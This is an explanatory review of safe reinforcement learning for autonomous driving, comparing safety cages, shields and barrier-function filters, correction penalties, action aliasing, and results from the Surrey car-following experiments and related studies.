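Krasowski and colleagues tested the four records on two balancing tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and holding a simulated quadrotor (a small drone with four rotors) in position. The quadrotor could move only within a vertical plane. They used five algorithms: the off-policy algorithms TD3 (a refinement of DDPG), SAC and DQN, and two versions of PPO. They ran each algorithm with ten random seeds.

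They also compared three ways of keeping actions safe. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which was chosen at random in the main comparison. *Projection* moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. *Masking* lets the policy choose only from safe actions. All three used a set of safe states, calculated in advance, to determine which actions were safe.

The protected controllers never left the safe set, while the unprotected ones still did occasionally after their learning had levelled off. On the drone task, replacement earned more reward and needed fewer interventions than projection or masking, averaged over the algorithms.

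Storing the proposed action with a penalty worked best, giving the highest reward and the fewest interventions under both replacement and projection. It also beat the average of the unprotected controllers. A constant penalty was enough to improve performance. Storing the executed action, alone or together with the penalised proposal, helped under projection but reduced performance under replacement, most clearly with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes actions more, so the policy would have been less likely to choose the executed action itself. They recommend storing the penalised proposal where possible, and the executed action only for off-policy algorithms.

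How these results apply to driving depends on which method the safety cage uses. When the policy brakes too little, Kuutti and colleagues' cage applies exactly the minimum required braking, which is the nearest permitted action. This is projection, even though the cage replaces the policy's command in the everyday sense. The relevant benchmark results are therefore those for projection, not the success of replacement. The choice of what to store matters more under projection, because storing the policy's proposed action alone did considerably worse there than under replacement.

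Judging by the benchmark, an off-policy learner with this kind of cage should therefore learn best from the proposed action with a penalty, next best from the executed action, and least well from the proposed action without a penalty. Learning from the executed action remains risky for an on-policy learner, as the bell-curve example shows.

Another drawback of projection is that it concentrates experience at the limit. Whenever the policy brakes too little at a headway of 1.2 seconds, the cage sets the braking to exactly 40%. The memory then holds many examples of 40% braking and few of 60%, which might be better. Random replacement spreads the examples over the whole permitted range, which may be one reason it did well. A driving cage could choose a random value between 40% and 100%, but the ride would be so jerky that this would make sense only in a simulator. For future work, Krasowski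 and colleagues propose a milder remedy, moving the action a learned distance past the limit into the permitted range.

Both tasks in the benchmark reward the controller for staying near a resting point in the middle of the safe set, so the reward also encourages safe behavior. Neither task involves another road user. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty may need careful tuning on other tasks, or may fail if the policy finds a way to avoid it without doing the task.

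### Why the learner cannot tell unsafe proposals apart

The benefit of a penalty has a mathematical explanation. On the pedal scale from −1 to 1, let *m* be the minimum braking. The executed action is then

$$\phi(a) = \min(a, -m)$$

With *m* = 0.4, a proposal of full accelerator leads to 40% braking, and so does a proposal of 39% braking. The next state and the headway reward are identical. Without a penalty the two proposals must therefore have the same value:

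$$Q(s, a) = Q(s, -m) \quad \text{for all } a > -m$$

Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. A DDPG actor improves by following the critic's slope, which shows whether slightly more or slightly less pedal would score better. Above −0.4 the slope is zero, so the actor gets no signal to change. Markgraf and colleagues call this a "flat-lining critic".

Their result covers any number of controls and any convex set of safe actions (one without dents or holes). Unsafe actions with the same nearest safe action are indistinguishable. If a car both steers and brakes, some information can survive, because two unsafe actions may end up at different points on the edge of the safe set. With a single pedal, every unsafe action ends up at the same edge point.

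This can reduce performance even if the cage always stays on. Suppose the best action is to brake at 60%. If the policy proposes +0.3, the cage applies 40% braking, and the flat critic gives the policy no indication that 60% would be better. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the effect with a single state of a quadrotor task. Without protection, the policy reached the best safe action after 50 updates. With projection, it kept proposing an unsafe action, and the nearest safe action was not the best one.

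A neural network critic tends to smooth its estimates, so some of the slope from the permitted range can carry over into the forbidden one, where a perfectly accurate critic would be flat. Markgraf and colleagues note that an inaccurate critic may therefore suffer less from aliasing than an accurate one, but a designer can hardly rely on this.

A penalty removes the tie between permitted and forbidden proposals, but its form determines how much the policy can learn. The table compares the constant penalty of 0.1 with one equal to the square of the shortfall, the difference between the proposed and the executed action. The minimum braking is 40% throughout, and *r* is the headway reward for braking at 40%:

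| Proposed action | Executed action | No penalty | Constant penalty | Squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | −0.4 | r | r − 0.1 | r − 1.96 |
| +0.3 | −0.4 | r | r − 0.1 | r − 0.49 |
| −0.3 | −0.4 | r | r − 0.1 | r − 0.01 |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | r | r | r |

The constant penalty creates a step at −0.4 but adds no slope on either side, so full accelerator and 30% braking receive the same penalty. The learner can find the step only if it sometimes tries actions on both sides. When actions are drawn from the bell curve centred on +0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, only about one in 4,300 reaches −0.4, compared with about one in 12 when the standard deviation is 0.5. The policy therefore learns more from a constant penalty while it explores widely than after it has settled.

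The penalty can also teach the policy to avoid situations that trigger the cage. At a headway of 1.7 seconds the headway rule is inactive, so the car carries out whatever the policy proposes and the critic can learn different values for different proposals. If accelerating at that headway leads to a one-second intervention shortly afterwards, it lowers the expected return by up to 2.2. This gives the critic a gradient that favours easing off, even though the penalty itself is constant. For driving this is probably the more useful lesson, since a policy that eases off early enough rarely needs the cage.

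The squared penalty adds a slope throughout the forbidden range. Markgraf and colleagues write it with an adjustable weight *w*:

$$h = w\,\big(a - \phi(a)\big)^2$$

At +0.3 and with *w* = 1, moving the proposal slightly towards the brake reduces the penalty by 1.4 times the change. The policy can therefore learn which way to correct its proposal, as well as that the proposal was wrong. But the slope shrinks as the proposal approaches the limit. A shortfall of 0.05 adds a penalty of only 0.0025, so a policy could settle just short of the required braking with almost no penalty. To prevent this, a designer could add a small constant penalty to the squared one.

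Markgraf and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one on electricity demand and one with real quadrotors, in which proportional penalties often outperformed constant penalties or no penalty. These results fit the argument about slopes, but they don't show how large the difference would be for a car.

### Environment or policy?

So far the cage has been part of the environment, which responds to the action the policy proposes. A designer can instead treat the cage as the last stage of the policy, so that the policy's output is the executed action. The learning algorithm then differentiates through the cage, calculating how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed action.

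Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same for both designs. For algorithms such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), whose critic rates states rather than actions, the individual updates are also identical. For deterministic policies like those of TD3 and DDPG, learning differs between the two designs.

When the cage permits a proposal, φ(a) = *a*, so a small change in the proposal passes through in full. When it forbids one, φ(a) = −*m*, so a small change has no effect and the derivative is exactly zero. If the cage is part of the environment, the critic has to learn that these changes have no effect, and an imperfect critic may still produce a nonzero gradient. Making the cage part of the policy puts the zero derivative directly into the gradient calculation, so the result doesn't depend on the critic's accuracy.

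Experiments by Markgraf and colleagues supported this. They compared the designs on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task with obstacles and a building's energy system, with seven training runs for each method. A2C gave the same results in both designs. With TD3 and no penalty, the environment design was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the policy design was slightly better. Several runs of the policy design never converged to a workable policy.

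A reward penalty cannot fix the policy design, because its effect would still have to pass through the zero derivative. One remedy adds the squared shortfall directly to the actor's loss. This pushes a proposal of +0.3 towards −0.4 but no further, and it counts only the current step. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties from the proposed action. This critic can move the policy well inside the safe range, and it did better on the three tasks where safety and performance mostly aligned. The direct remedy did better in navigation, where the best route runs close to the obstacles.

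With these remedies, at least one version of the policy design matched or beat the environment design with penalties on every task. The policy design also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, mainly because the algorithm had to differentiate through an optimisation problem at each step. A cage that takes the maximum of three numbers would avoid this extra computation, since its derivative is always 0 or 1. But the derivative is 0 exactly when the cage intervenes, so including it would help little.

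In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use the policy design for a simulated four-legged robot. They call the gap between proposed and executed actions "policy–filter mismatch". Their filter is a formula that the algorithm can differentiate. They train the policy with PPO plus an "anticipation loss" that teaches it to need fewer corrections.

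Penalties do not always help. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments with A2C, they clearly improved the pendulum and quadrotor results but slightly worsened navigation. On the pendulum task with the environment design, too large a penalty weight also reduced performance significantly.

Highway following with Kuutti and colleagues' cage should be one of the easier cases. The policy earns the most reward at a headway of two seconds, and the headway rule acts only at 1.6 seconds or less, so the policy can follow at the best-rewarded distance without being penalised. But under a stricter rule such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, with the example values given earlier, a two-second headway at 30 m/s is too short. Penalising it would conflict with the headway reward, and the policy would have to compromise between the two.

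*FAITH* (2026) avoids such compromises by leaving safety out of the reward. PPO learns from the proposed action and the return obtained after filtering, so the policy adapts to the filter as part of its environment. This suits a system that keeps its filter in use. But if the car later drives without its cage, the policy may still propose 30% accelerator at a headway of 1.2 seconds, because during training that proposal always resulted in braking.

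## What did the original highway experiments find?

The two-rule cage comes from a series of simulator experiments at the University of Surrey, published between 2019 and 2021. The researchers reported no collisions in any run with the cage on. Networks trained with the cage also drove for ten hours without a crash after the researchers switched it off. But a full-size network trained without a cage did the same, so the clearest benefit appeared in a network the researchers had deliberately weakened.

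### A network that copies a simulated driver

In the 2019 cage study, Kuutti and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate the pedal positions of IPG Driver, the rule-based driver that comes with the commercial vehicle simulator IPG CarMaker. They set IPG Driver to follow a lead car at a headway of two seconds and recorded about two hours of its driving, or 375,000 training examples. The road was always dry, and the lead car stayed between 17 and 30 m/s and never changed speed by more than 2 m/s per second.

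The tests were harder than the training. The lead car could reach 40 m/s, the friction coefficient varied between 0.4 and 1.0, and about once an hour the lead car braked at 3 to 6 m/s². A ten-hour test therefore contained about ten of these emergencies, which never occurred in the training data.

The researchers trained a full-size network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons and a deliberately small one with a single hidden layer of 10. In ten hours, the full-size network never triggered the cage, and its headway never fell below 1.74 seconds. Measured by minimum headway, it was safer than IPG Driver, the driver it copied, whose headway fell to 1.05 seconds, well inside the range where the headway rule requires braking.

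The small network handled ordinary following, even on slippery roads, but not emergencies. When the lead car braked hard, the network slowed down at first. Then, in a situation unlike any in its training data, it accelerated and hit the car ahead. Without the cage, it crashed six times in ten hours.

With the cage on, the network didn't crash. The cage changed 360 commands, which amounted to 14.4 seconds or 0.04% of the driving time. Each time, the cage's braking restored a safe headway and the network then resumed control. This is direct evidence that the cage protects the car, because the same network drove under the same kind of conditions with and without it.

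### Retraining on the corrections

Kuutti and colleagues then added these corrections to the training data and trained the small network for another 100,000 steps. In a new ten-hour test, again with the cage on, interventions fell from 360 to 198 and the minimum headway rose from 0.78 to 1.15 seconds.

The new training data contained about one correction for every 800 examples from the original recordings. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra training alone. The average headway also moved closer to the target, from 1.88 to 1.99 seconds, although the corrections contained no information about ordinary following. The study didn't include a second network with the same extra training but no corrections, which would have separated the two effects.

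The cage stayed on during the retest, so the result doesn't show whether the retrained network could have avoided crashes by itself. The network still braked too gently 198 times.

The researchers modelled this procedure on DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Imitation learners tend to drift into situations that the expert's recordings don't cover, where one mistake makes the next more likely. DAgger addresses this problem.

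Suppose a network makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the expert encounters, and drives for *T* steps. The expected number of mistakes would be *T*ε if they had no effect on later steps, but Ross and colleagues point out that it can be as high as *T*²ε when they do. With a mistake rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the expected number rises from 0.1 to as many as 10.

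DAgger works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and the network trains on the recordings.
2. The network drives and gets into situations of its own making.
3. The expert labels every one of those situations with the action it would have taken.
4. The algorithm adds the new examples to the old ones and retrains the network on all of them.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, usually many times.

With enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

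$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here *J* is the total cost of a drive, π* is the expert and π̂ is the learned policy. ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and *O*(1) is an amount that doesn't grow with *T*. *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. If *u* stays small, the extra cost grows in proportion to *T* instead of its square. On a highway, one wrong pedal command at a two-second headway adds little to the cost because a good driver can easily correct it, but the same command just before a collision may add a great deal.

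*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert in DAgger as indicating whether it agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. A safety cage provides a rough check on the learner's action and sets only a minimum for the correction.

Replacing a DAgger expert with a cage loses some information. The expert also labels the seconds before an emergency, when easing off the accelerator would have been enough. The cage provides labels only once the network is already braking too gently, so the network gets no example of acting earlier.

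Using the cage's minimum braking as the training label causes another problem, because the training method penalises errors in both directions equally. The network will therefore sometimes brake slightly less than the label, which triggers the cage again. This may account for some of the 198 remaining interventions. Kuutti and colleagues also did only one round of retraining and suggest repeated rounds as future work.

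### Moving the cage into reinforcement learning

In 2021, Kuutti and colleagues included the safety cage in the training loop. The task was again to follow a lead car in a single highway lane at a two-second headway. The lead car drove at 17 to 40 m/s and braked hard about once an hour. They trained the policy with DDPG for 5,000 episodes of up to five minutes each, which amounts to up to 417 hours of driving with roughly 400 emergencies.

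CarMaker was too slow for this much training, a problem Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019) had already encountered in *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Longitudinal Control Using Advantage Actor Critic*. The simulator could run at about 20 times real time, but at that speed up to 300 milliseconds of simulated time passed between commands instead of 40. The researchers therefore trained a separate neural network to predict the car's next speed from its current speed, acceleration, pedal positions and road friction.

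This vehicle model was trained on 45 hours of CarMaker driving, about 2.4 million time steps. On data held back from training, its speed predictions were off by an average of 0.19%. In one typical highway drive, the largest error was about 0.4 m/s. The 2021 study trained its policies with this model, then ran the ten-hour driving tests in CarMaker itself. A policy that worked only by exploiting errors in the vehicle model would probably have done badly in those tests.

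The headway reward also came from the earlier paper. It included a small bonus for moving towards the target headway, and the 2019 version also had a large penalty for a crash.

Kuutti and colleagues trained the full-size network in three ways. The table also includes the combination they left out:

| Training method | Cage overrides commands | Correction penalty | Collisions in training | Ten-hour test |
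|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG alone | No | No | 30 | Reported |
| DDPG with cage | Yes | No | Not reported | Not reported |
| DDPG with cage and penalty | Yes | Yes | 0 | Reported |
| DDPG with penalty only | No | Yes | Not trained | None |

All three trained networks eventually reached the same reward. The network with the cage and the penalty reached it first, even though the penalties lowered its reward at the beginning. It learned faster than the network with the cage but no penalty. Kuutti and colleagues show this in a plot of rewards but don't state how many episodes the cage saved.

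The difference between 30 collisions and none matters most for training in a real car, where even one crash is unacceptable. In a simulator, 30 crashes in 5,000 episodes matter little, because running every crashed episode for its full five minutes would have added at most 30 episodes' worth of experience. The faster learning therefore probably came mainly from the penalty and the narrower range of situations the network had to explore.

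The missing combination, a penalty without the cage, would help to test this. If a penalty alone speeds up learning just as much, a designer working in a simulator could let the car crash and still get the benefit. The test result for the cage without a penalty is also missing. The ten-hour tests can therefore show what the cage and penalty achieve together, but not how much each contributes.

The paper also does not specify what counts as a breach of the cage. The 0.1 penalty might apply only when the learner proposes too little braking, or whenever the headway or time to collision crosses a threshold. At a headway of 1.2 seconds, a policy that brakes at 60% would avoid the penalty under the first definition, because the cage requires only 40%. Under the second, it would be penalized however hard it braked. The second definition would therefore teach the policy to keep its distance, but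 would give it less incentive to brake correctly once it was too close.

Kuutti and colleagues have released their training code, so another team could check both this point and which action the replay memory stored before repeating the experiment. The accompanying instructions cover only how to install and run the code.

### Ten hours of driving with the cage off

For the final tests, Kuutti and colleagues switched the cage off and ran 120 five-minute episodes in CarMaker for each network. They also trained a small network with and without the cage, and used two controllers from their earlier work for comparison:

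| Controller | Minimum headway | Mean headway | Smallest gap | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPG Driver | 1.05 s | 2.55 s | 10.7 m | 0 |
| Earlier network trained with A2C | 1.11 s | 2.01 s | 7.8 m | 0 |
| Full-size network, trained without cage | 1.53 s | 2.02 s | 15.3 m | 0 |
| Full-size network, trained with cage | 1.69 s | 2.02 s | 13.4 m | 0 |
| Small network, trained without cage | 0 s | 1.31 s | 0 m | 120 |
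| Small network, trained with cage | 0.79 s | 2.03 s | 5.8 m | 0 |

Both networks trained with the cage also had the correction penalty.

For the full-size networks, training with the cage raised the minimum headway by 0.16 seconds, or about 5 metres at 30 m/s. The average headway was the same, so the network didn't gain this margin by following at a greater distance overall. Its headway also stayed above 1.6 seconds throughout, so the headway rule would never have required it to brake, whereas the network trained without the cage dropped below that threshold. This is what one would expect if the penalty had taught the policy to avoid triggering the cage.

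A minimum headway comes from a single moment in ten hours, probably during one of about ten emergencies. The paper doesn't specify whether both networks faced the same emergencies on equally slippery roads. If not, one harder emergency could explain the whole difference. Kuutti and colleagues write that the difference "is not significant by itself", but their conclusion presents it as evidence of a safer policy.

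The network trained with the cage had a longer minimum headway but a smaller minimum gap, at 13.4 metres compared with 15.3 metres for the network trained without it. The ranking can differ between the two measures because headway also depends on speed and the two minimums can occur at different moments. The cage-trained network's headway never fell below 1.69 seconds, so its speed at a gap of 13.4 metres can't have been more than 13.4 / 1.69 = 7.9 m/s. The same calculation gives at most 10 m/s for the other network.

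At these speeds, full braking would stop the cars within about 8 and 13 metres respectively, even with a friction coefficient of 0.4, and both gaps were longer than that. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that the cage-trained network was less safe, but it also shows that which network looks better depends on the measure.

The absence of crashes is weak evidence about rare failures. A network that crashed in one emergency out of five would still have about an 11% chance of getting through ten without a crash.

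The contrast between the small networks is much larger. The one trained without the cage crashed in all 120 episodes, and the one trained with it never crashed. Luck in the test episodes can't explain that difference. But the cage-trained network kept only a thin margin. Its minimum headway was 0.79 seconds, at which the cage would have required about 71% braking.

Both small networks had one hidden layer of 50 neurons and lacked the memory layer that lets the full-size network take earlier time steps into account. Kuutti and colleagues left the training settings for these networks untuned because they wanted to see how the cage affects an unsafe system.

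The small network trained without the cage must have crashed because its learning process failed, not just because of its size. A network with the same structure drove safely after training with the cage, so 50 neurons are enough for a workable policy. The 2019 imitation network had only 10 and crashed six times in ten hours. The cage is one way to fix a failed learning process, but better settings or a second attempt with the same settings might also have worked.

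### A lead car that tries to cause crashes

Ordinary traffic rarely produces the situations in which a following car is likely to crash. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, therefore replaced the scripted lead car with a second learner. This adversary earns a reward for making the headway as short as possible:

$$r_A = \min\left(\frac{1}{TH},\; 100\right)$$

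The agent receives a reward of 0.5 per time step at a headway of two seconds, and 2 at half a second. The reward is capped at 100 so that it doesn't become infinite as the gap closes.

The adversary observes the following car's speed and acceleration, the relative speed and the headway, but has no access to the network's internals. It controls only the lead car's acceleration, between −6 and 2 m/s², and must keep that car's speed within a fixed range. Its driving is otherwise unrestricted. Kuutti and colleagues chose these limits so that a good driver could avoid every collision. Any crash is therefore due to an error in how the following car was controlled.

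A rough calculation supports this even for a slippery road. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s with a two-second headway, and the lead car brakes at 6 m/s² until it reaches its minimum speed of 12 m/s. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the following car can brake at only about 3.9 m/s². If it brakes fully at once, the gap shrinks by about 14 metres, from 60 to 46. The minimum speed helps a great deal because it prevents the lead car from stopping in the lane.

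The 2020 study tested the full-size imitation network and the network trained with A2C. Both had completed ten hours of ordinary driving without a collision. The imitation network had looked safer, with a minimum headway of 1.74 seconds compared with 1.11 seconds for the A2C network.

The researchers trained five adversaries against each network in each of four speed ranges, with 2,500 episodes per adversary. The imitation network crashed 11,227 times and the A2C network 16 times. The adversaries exposed a flaw in the imitation network. When its headway was longer than two seconds, it kept accelerating to close the gap, even if the lead car was slowing sharply.

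Ranking the two networks by minimum headway in ordinary traffic gave the wrong order here, which is another reason to be cautious about the difference between 1.53 and 1.69 seconds in the later tests.

In 2021, Kuutti and colleagues used the same method on their new networks, again with the cage off. For each network, they trained three adversaries with the lead car limited to 17 to 40 m/s, as in the network's own training, and three with it limited to 12 to 30 m/s, which makes crashes easier to cause. Each network faced 15,000 episodes, or up to 1,250 hours of driving against an adversary, compared with ten hours in ordinary traffic.

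Both full-size networks kept a safe distance in both speed ranges. The one trained with the cage had a slightly longer average headway, and its results varied much less between adversaries. The small network kept crashing when trained without the cage but avoided collisions when trained with it, although the adversaries shortened its headway considerably in the lower speed range.

This is better evidence of safe driving than the ten-hour tests, because the adversaries search for dangerous situations. But three adversaries don't search very widely, and a fourth might have found a weakness that they missed. In the 2020 study, each adversary usually settled on a single way of causing crashes, and different training runs led to very different ones. One adversary sped up and slowed down repeatedly until the following car was accelerating hard towards it, then braked as hard as it could. Another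 slowed both cars down, then sped up and waited for the follower to catch up before braking.

Adversaries can also help with training. In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) trained an imitation network against several adversaries at once, without a cage. The network learned to make the adversaries fail, while an extra term in its training objective kept its actions close to those of the original network. Without that term, it tended to become too cautious or lose its ability to drive in normal traffic. The trained network had up to 90.25% fewer collisions with new adversaries than the original.

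This approach exposes the learner to more danger, whereas a safety cage removes some of it. Since both led to policies that were harder to make crash into a lead car, a direct comparison would be useful. But the *ARC* experiments started from an imitation network, so their figures can't be compared directly with those for DDPG with a cage.

### How much could depend on a single training run?

The three adversaries in the 2021 tests all faced the same trained network. The variation between them shows how much the result depends on the adversary, but not how much it would change if the researchers retrained the driving policy. Kuutti and colleagues appear to report only one training run for each version of the policy.

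Repeated runs matter because two reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can produce policies of very different quality. Each run starts with random network weights, adds random noise for exploration and uses randomly chosen traffic.

The collision counts from training are the least vulnerable to this problem, because the cage acts directly on every dangerous command, whatever the network has learned. It prevented collisions through up to 417 hours of simulated driving. But the small gain in minimum headway could easily disappear or reverse in another run. So could the faster learning, especially as the researchers don't report how much faster it was.

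The small networks are harder to judge. Their test results differ widely, but all 120 crashes by one network come from a single training run. If training a small network failed half the time, with or without a cage, a single run of each would show a failure without the cage and a success with it one time in four.

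## Do other driving studies find the same benefits?

Research groups outside Surrey have also tested whether a safety cage reduces collisions during training, speeds up learning and improves the final policy. Most derived their safety checks from a traffic model instead of choosing thresholds by hand, and the groups' tasks range from car following to crossing a junction. Nearly all found fewer collisions during training. The results on learning speed are mostly favourable. The results on the final policy conflict and depend heavily on whether the check is still active during testing.

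### Car following with control barrier functions

One common way to derive a check from a model is a *control barrier function*. This is a formula *h* that turns the state of the vehicle into a safety margin. The margin is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For car following, *h* could be the gap minus the distance the car needs for braking. At each time step, the filter permits only actions that satisfy

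$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\, h(s_t)$$

The designer chooses η between 0 and 1, and the margin may shrink by at most this fraction in one step. With η = 0.01 and steps of 40 milliseconds, a margin of 20 metres may shrink by 0.2 metres per step, or 5 m/s. At a margin of 10 metres, it may shrink at only 2.5 m/s. The car can keep approaching the limit but never crosses it. If the policy proposes an action that breaks this condition, the filter changes the action only as much as needed to meet it.

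The Surrey cage does nothing above its thresholds, whereas a barrier function tightens its restriction gradually. But a barrier function works only if the vehicle has a suitable action in every state with a positive margin, so *h* has to describe a controlled invariant set. Finding such an *h* can take a lot of computation.

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, assumed that the designer already has a barrier function. They controlled the fourth car in a simulated chain of five. The reward favoured saving fuel in congested traffic and staying at least three metres from the neighbouring cars, while a safety filter enforced a distance of two metres. The filter started from a crude model that ignored the car's resistance to motion. During training, a statistical model estimated the crude model's error, and the filter kept an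 extra margin to allow for it. The safety guarantee therefore holds only with high probability.

With both DDPG and TRPO (an on-policy forerunner of PPO), the cars never came closer than two metres during training when the filter was on. Without it, almost all trials had collisions, even late in training. TRPO also learned faster with the filter and usually ended with a higher reward. DDPG never found a good policy with or without the filter, so a filter can protect a car without making its policy learn well.

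The faster learning with TRPO is hard to attribute to the filter alone. Cheng and colleagues also trained a second network to reproduce the filter's past corrections and added its output to the policy's proposal. If the filter had braked in some situation, the next version of the policy started from braking there. The plain algorithms had neither this network nor the model of the car.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (2021) reports a similar result for adaptive cruise control. Its filter kept the car out of states from which it could no longer recover, and training caused no safety violations, whereas conventional reinforcement learning did. The filter stayed on after training, so it is unknown whether the policy is safe without it.

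### Lane changes in recorded highway traffic

A car that changes lanes needs a more complex check, because braking is no longer always the safer response. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, built on Mirchevska and colleagues' 2018 lane-changing planner. Their policy decides whether to move left, move right or stay in its lane. Before each decision, a safety layer works out every position the surrounding vehicles could reach within physical limits and traffic rules. It then plans a path of up to 2.7 seconds for each choice and adds full braking at the end. If the path overlaps any of the reachable positions, the layer removes that choice. When no choice is left, a verified cruise controller takes over.

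The training data came from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German highways. The researchers removed one car at a time from the recordings and let the policy drive in its place. They used PPO to train two types of network, one with a memory for earlier time steps and one without, each once with the layer and once without it. All four policies, including the baselines trained without the layer, lost 100 points for a collision and further points for following too closely.

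The protected policies caused no collisions in training, and one million steps were enough for them, compared with three million for the others. But the layer's calculations made each step about 49 times slower, so training took 16 times as long overall. Learning in fewer steps doesn't justify that delay in a simulator, but it could be worthwhile on a real road, where each step takes driving time and carries a risk.

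In the tests, the protected policies again caused no collisions, while the unprotected ones crashed in about 1% of scenarios. But the protected policies reached their goal less often: 88% of the time with the memory and 75% without it, compared with 95% and 97% for the unprotected ones. Some of this loss comes from the layer, which leaves a car little room in dense traffic. The researchers therefore also switched the layer on for the policies that had trained without it. These then reached their goal in 87% of scenarios, again without collisions, so training with the layer brought no improvement for a car that keeps it on.

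With the layer off, the policies that had trained with it crashed in 23% and 27% of scenarios. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, tried to prevent this with a correction penalty. Wang's policy controls acceleration and turning rate directly, and a barrier-function layer changes these as little as possible. The penalty grows in proportion to the change. Wang trained one policy without the layer, one with it, and one with both the layer and the penalty, using a larger set of highD recordings. The tests also included SUMO, a traffic simulator in which other vehicles can react to the learner:

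| Training | Layer in test | Collisions, highD | Goal reached, highD | Collisions, SUMO | Goal reached, SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without layer | Off | 3.1% | 83.4% | 0.9% | 88.0% |
| With layer | On | 0% | 93.2% | 0% | 68.8% |
| With layer | Off | 29.3% | 47.7% | 4.5% | 35.3% |
| With layer and penalty | On | 0% | 88.1% | 0% | 82.4% |
| With layer and penalty | Off | 4.3% | 90.0% | 0.8% | 81.8% |

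With the layer off, the penalty reduced the collision rate in the recorded traffic from 29.3% to 4.3%. In SUMO, it also prevented the policy from driving off the road, which the policy trained without the penalty did in 34% of scenarios.

But the penalised policy was no safer than the one trained without a layer. It crashed slightly more often in the recorded highD traffic and slightly less often in SUMO. The highD test set contained about 900 scenarios, so the difference there is about 11 crashes, and a second training run could easily reverse it. The unprotected policy had also lost 1,000 points for every crash in training, so Wang too compared the layer with an ordinary collision penalty. In that comparison, the layer's clear advantage was during training, when the unprotected policy still crashed in about 5% of scenarios after its learning had levelled off.

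### Should a shield be active during training?

Designers who intend to keep a shield in the finished car can add it before or after training. Two studies compared these options on cars that had to follow the vehicle ahead as closely as possible without crashing, and reached opposite conclusions.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) tested cruise control along with four other tasks. To build the shield, an algorithm divides the possible states into regions, up to 1.5 million for cruise control, and uses simulation to sample where each action could lead. It then identifies the regions that have an action that keeps the car safe from then on. Because the algorithm relies on samples, it doesn't prove that the shield is safe. The researchers tested the shield with a driver that chose its actions at random. They found no unsafe runs and estimated, with 99% confidence, that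 the probability of a safe run was at least 99.9995%.

They then trained each version ten times. Policies trained with the shield from the start performed better than those given it after training, probably because a policy trained without the shield may come to rely on actions that the shield later blocks. They also trained unshielded policies with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for a safety violation. Larger penalties made the policies safer but never guaranteed safety, and the policies with the smallest penalties performed best only by committing violations.

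In *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), one learner controlled all the followers in platoons of two to ten cars. In simulated test drives, policies trained with a shield earned 22% to 44% less reward than policies given it only for the test. In the ten-car platoon, they earned 342 points instead of 608. Without any shield, the ten-car policy crashed in 983 of the 1,000 drives, although the six-car policy never crashed.

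The study attributes the lower reward to the lead car, which chose its acceleration at random. The car was very unlikely to speed up to its maximum and then brake to a standstill, but the shield had to guard against this. A learner without the shield could therefore earn more reward by keeping shorter gaps. The researchers say the effect needs more experiments.

The 2023 shield also gives the learner a set of safe actions to choose from, while the 2020 shield corrects the learner's choice afterwards. This correction can cause action aliasing, which may have worsened the 2020 learner's performance, though neither study tested this. If this explanation is right, the unfavourable 2020 result is more relevant to safety cages, which also correct actions after the policy chooses them.

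Two other studies found some of the same benefits. In a cruise-control test in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), the policy with a fixed shield was the most conservative of three and the first to slow down behind the lead car. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) found that shielded agents in a ten-car platoon learned much faster than an unshielded multi-agent version of PPO, and their policies varied less from run to run. However, the two versions also used different learning methods, so the shield may not be the reason.

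### Left turns and crowded intersections

Outside car following, the system most similar to the Surrey cage is a hand-written emergency brake for left turns. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (Aksjonov and Kyrki, 2022) tested it in the driving simulator CARLA. The car has to turn across the path of an oncoming vehicle, either before or after it passes. The rule calculates how long each vehicle will take to reach the point where their paths cross. If the two times are too close and the car is about to run out of braking distance, the brake overrides the policy.

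Aksjonov and Kyrki trained the policy with PPO for 1.2 million steps, deducting 25 points whenever the brake intervened. They show three drives with the finished policy, which passed in front once and yielded twice without triggering the brake. A second policy, trained with the brake but without the penalty, still triggered the brake when yielding, came to a full stop and gave a less comfortable ride. Like Wang's result, this suggests that a penalty helps, but it is based on only a handful of drives. Because no policy was trained entirely without the brake, the study can't show whether the brake made learning faster or safer.

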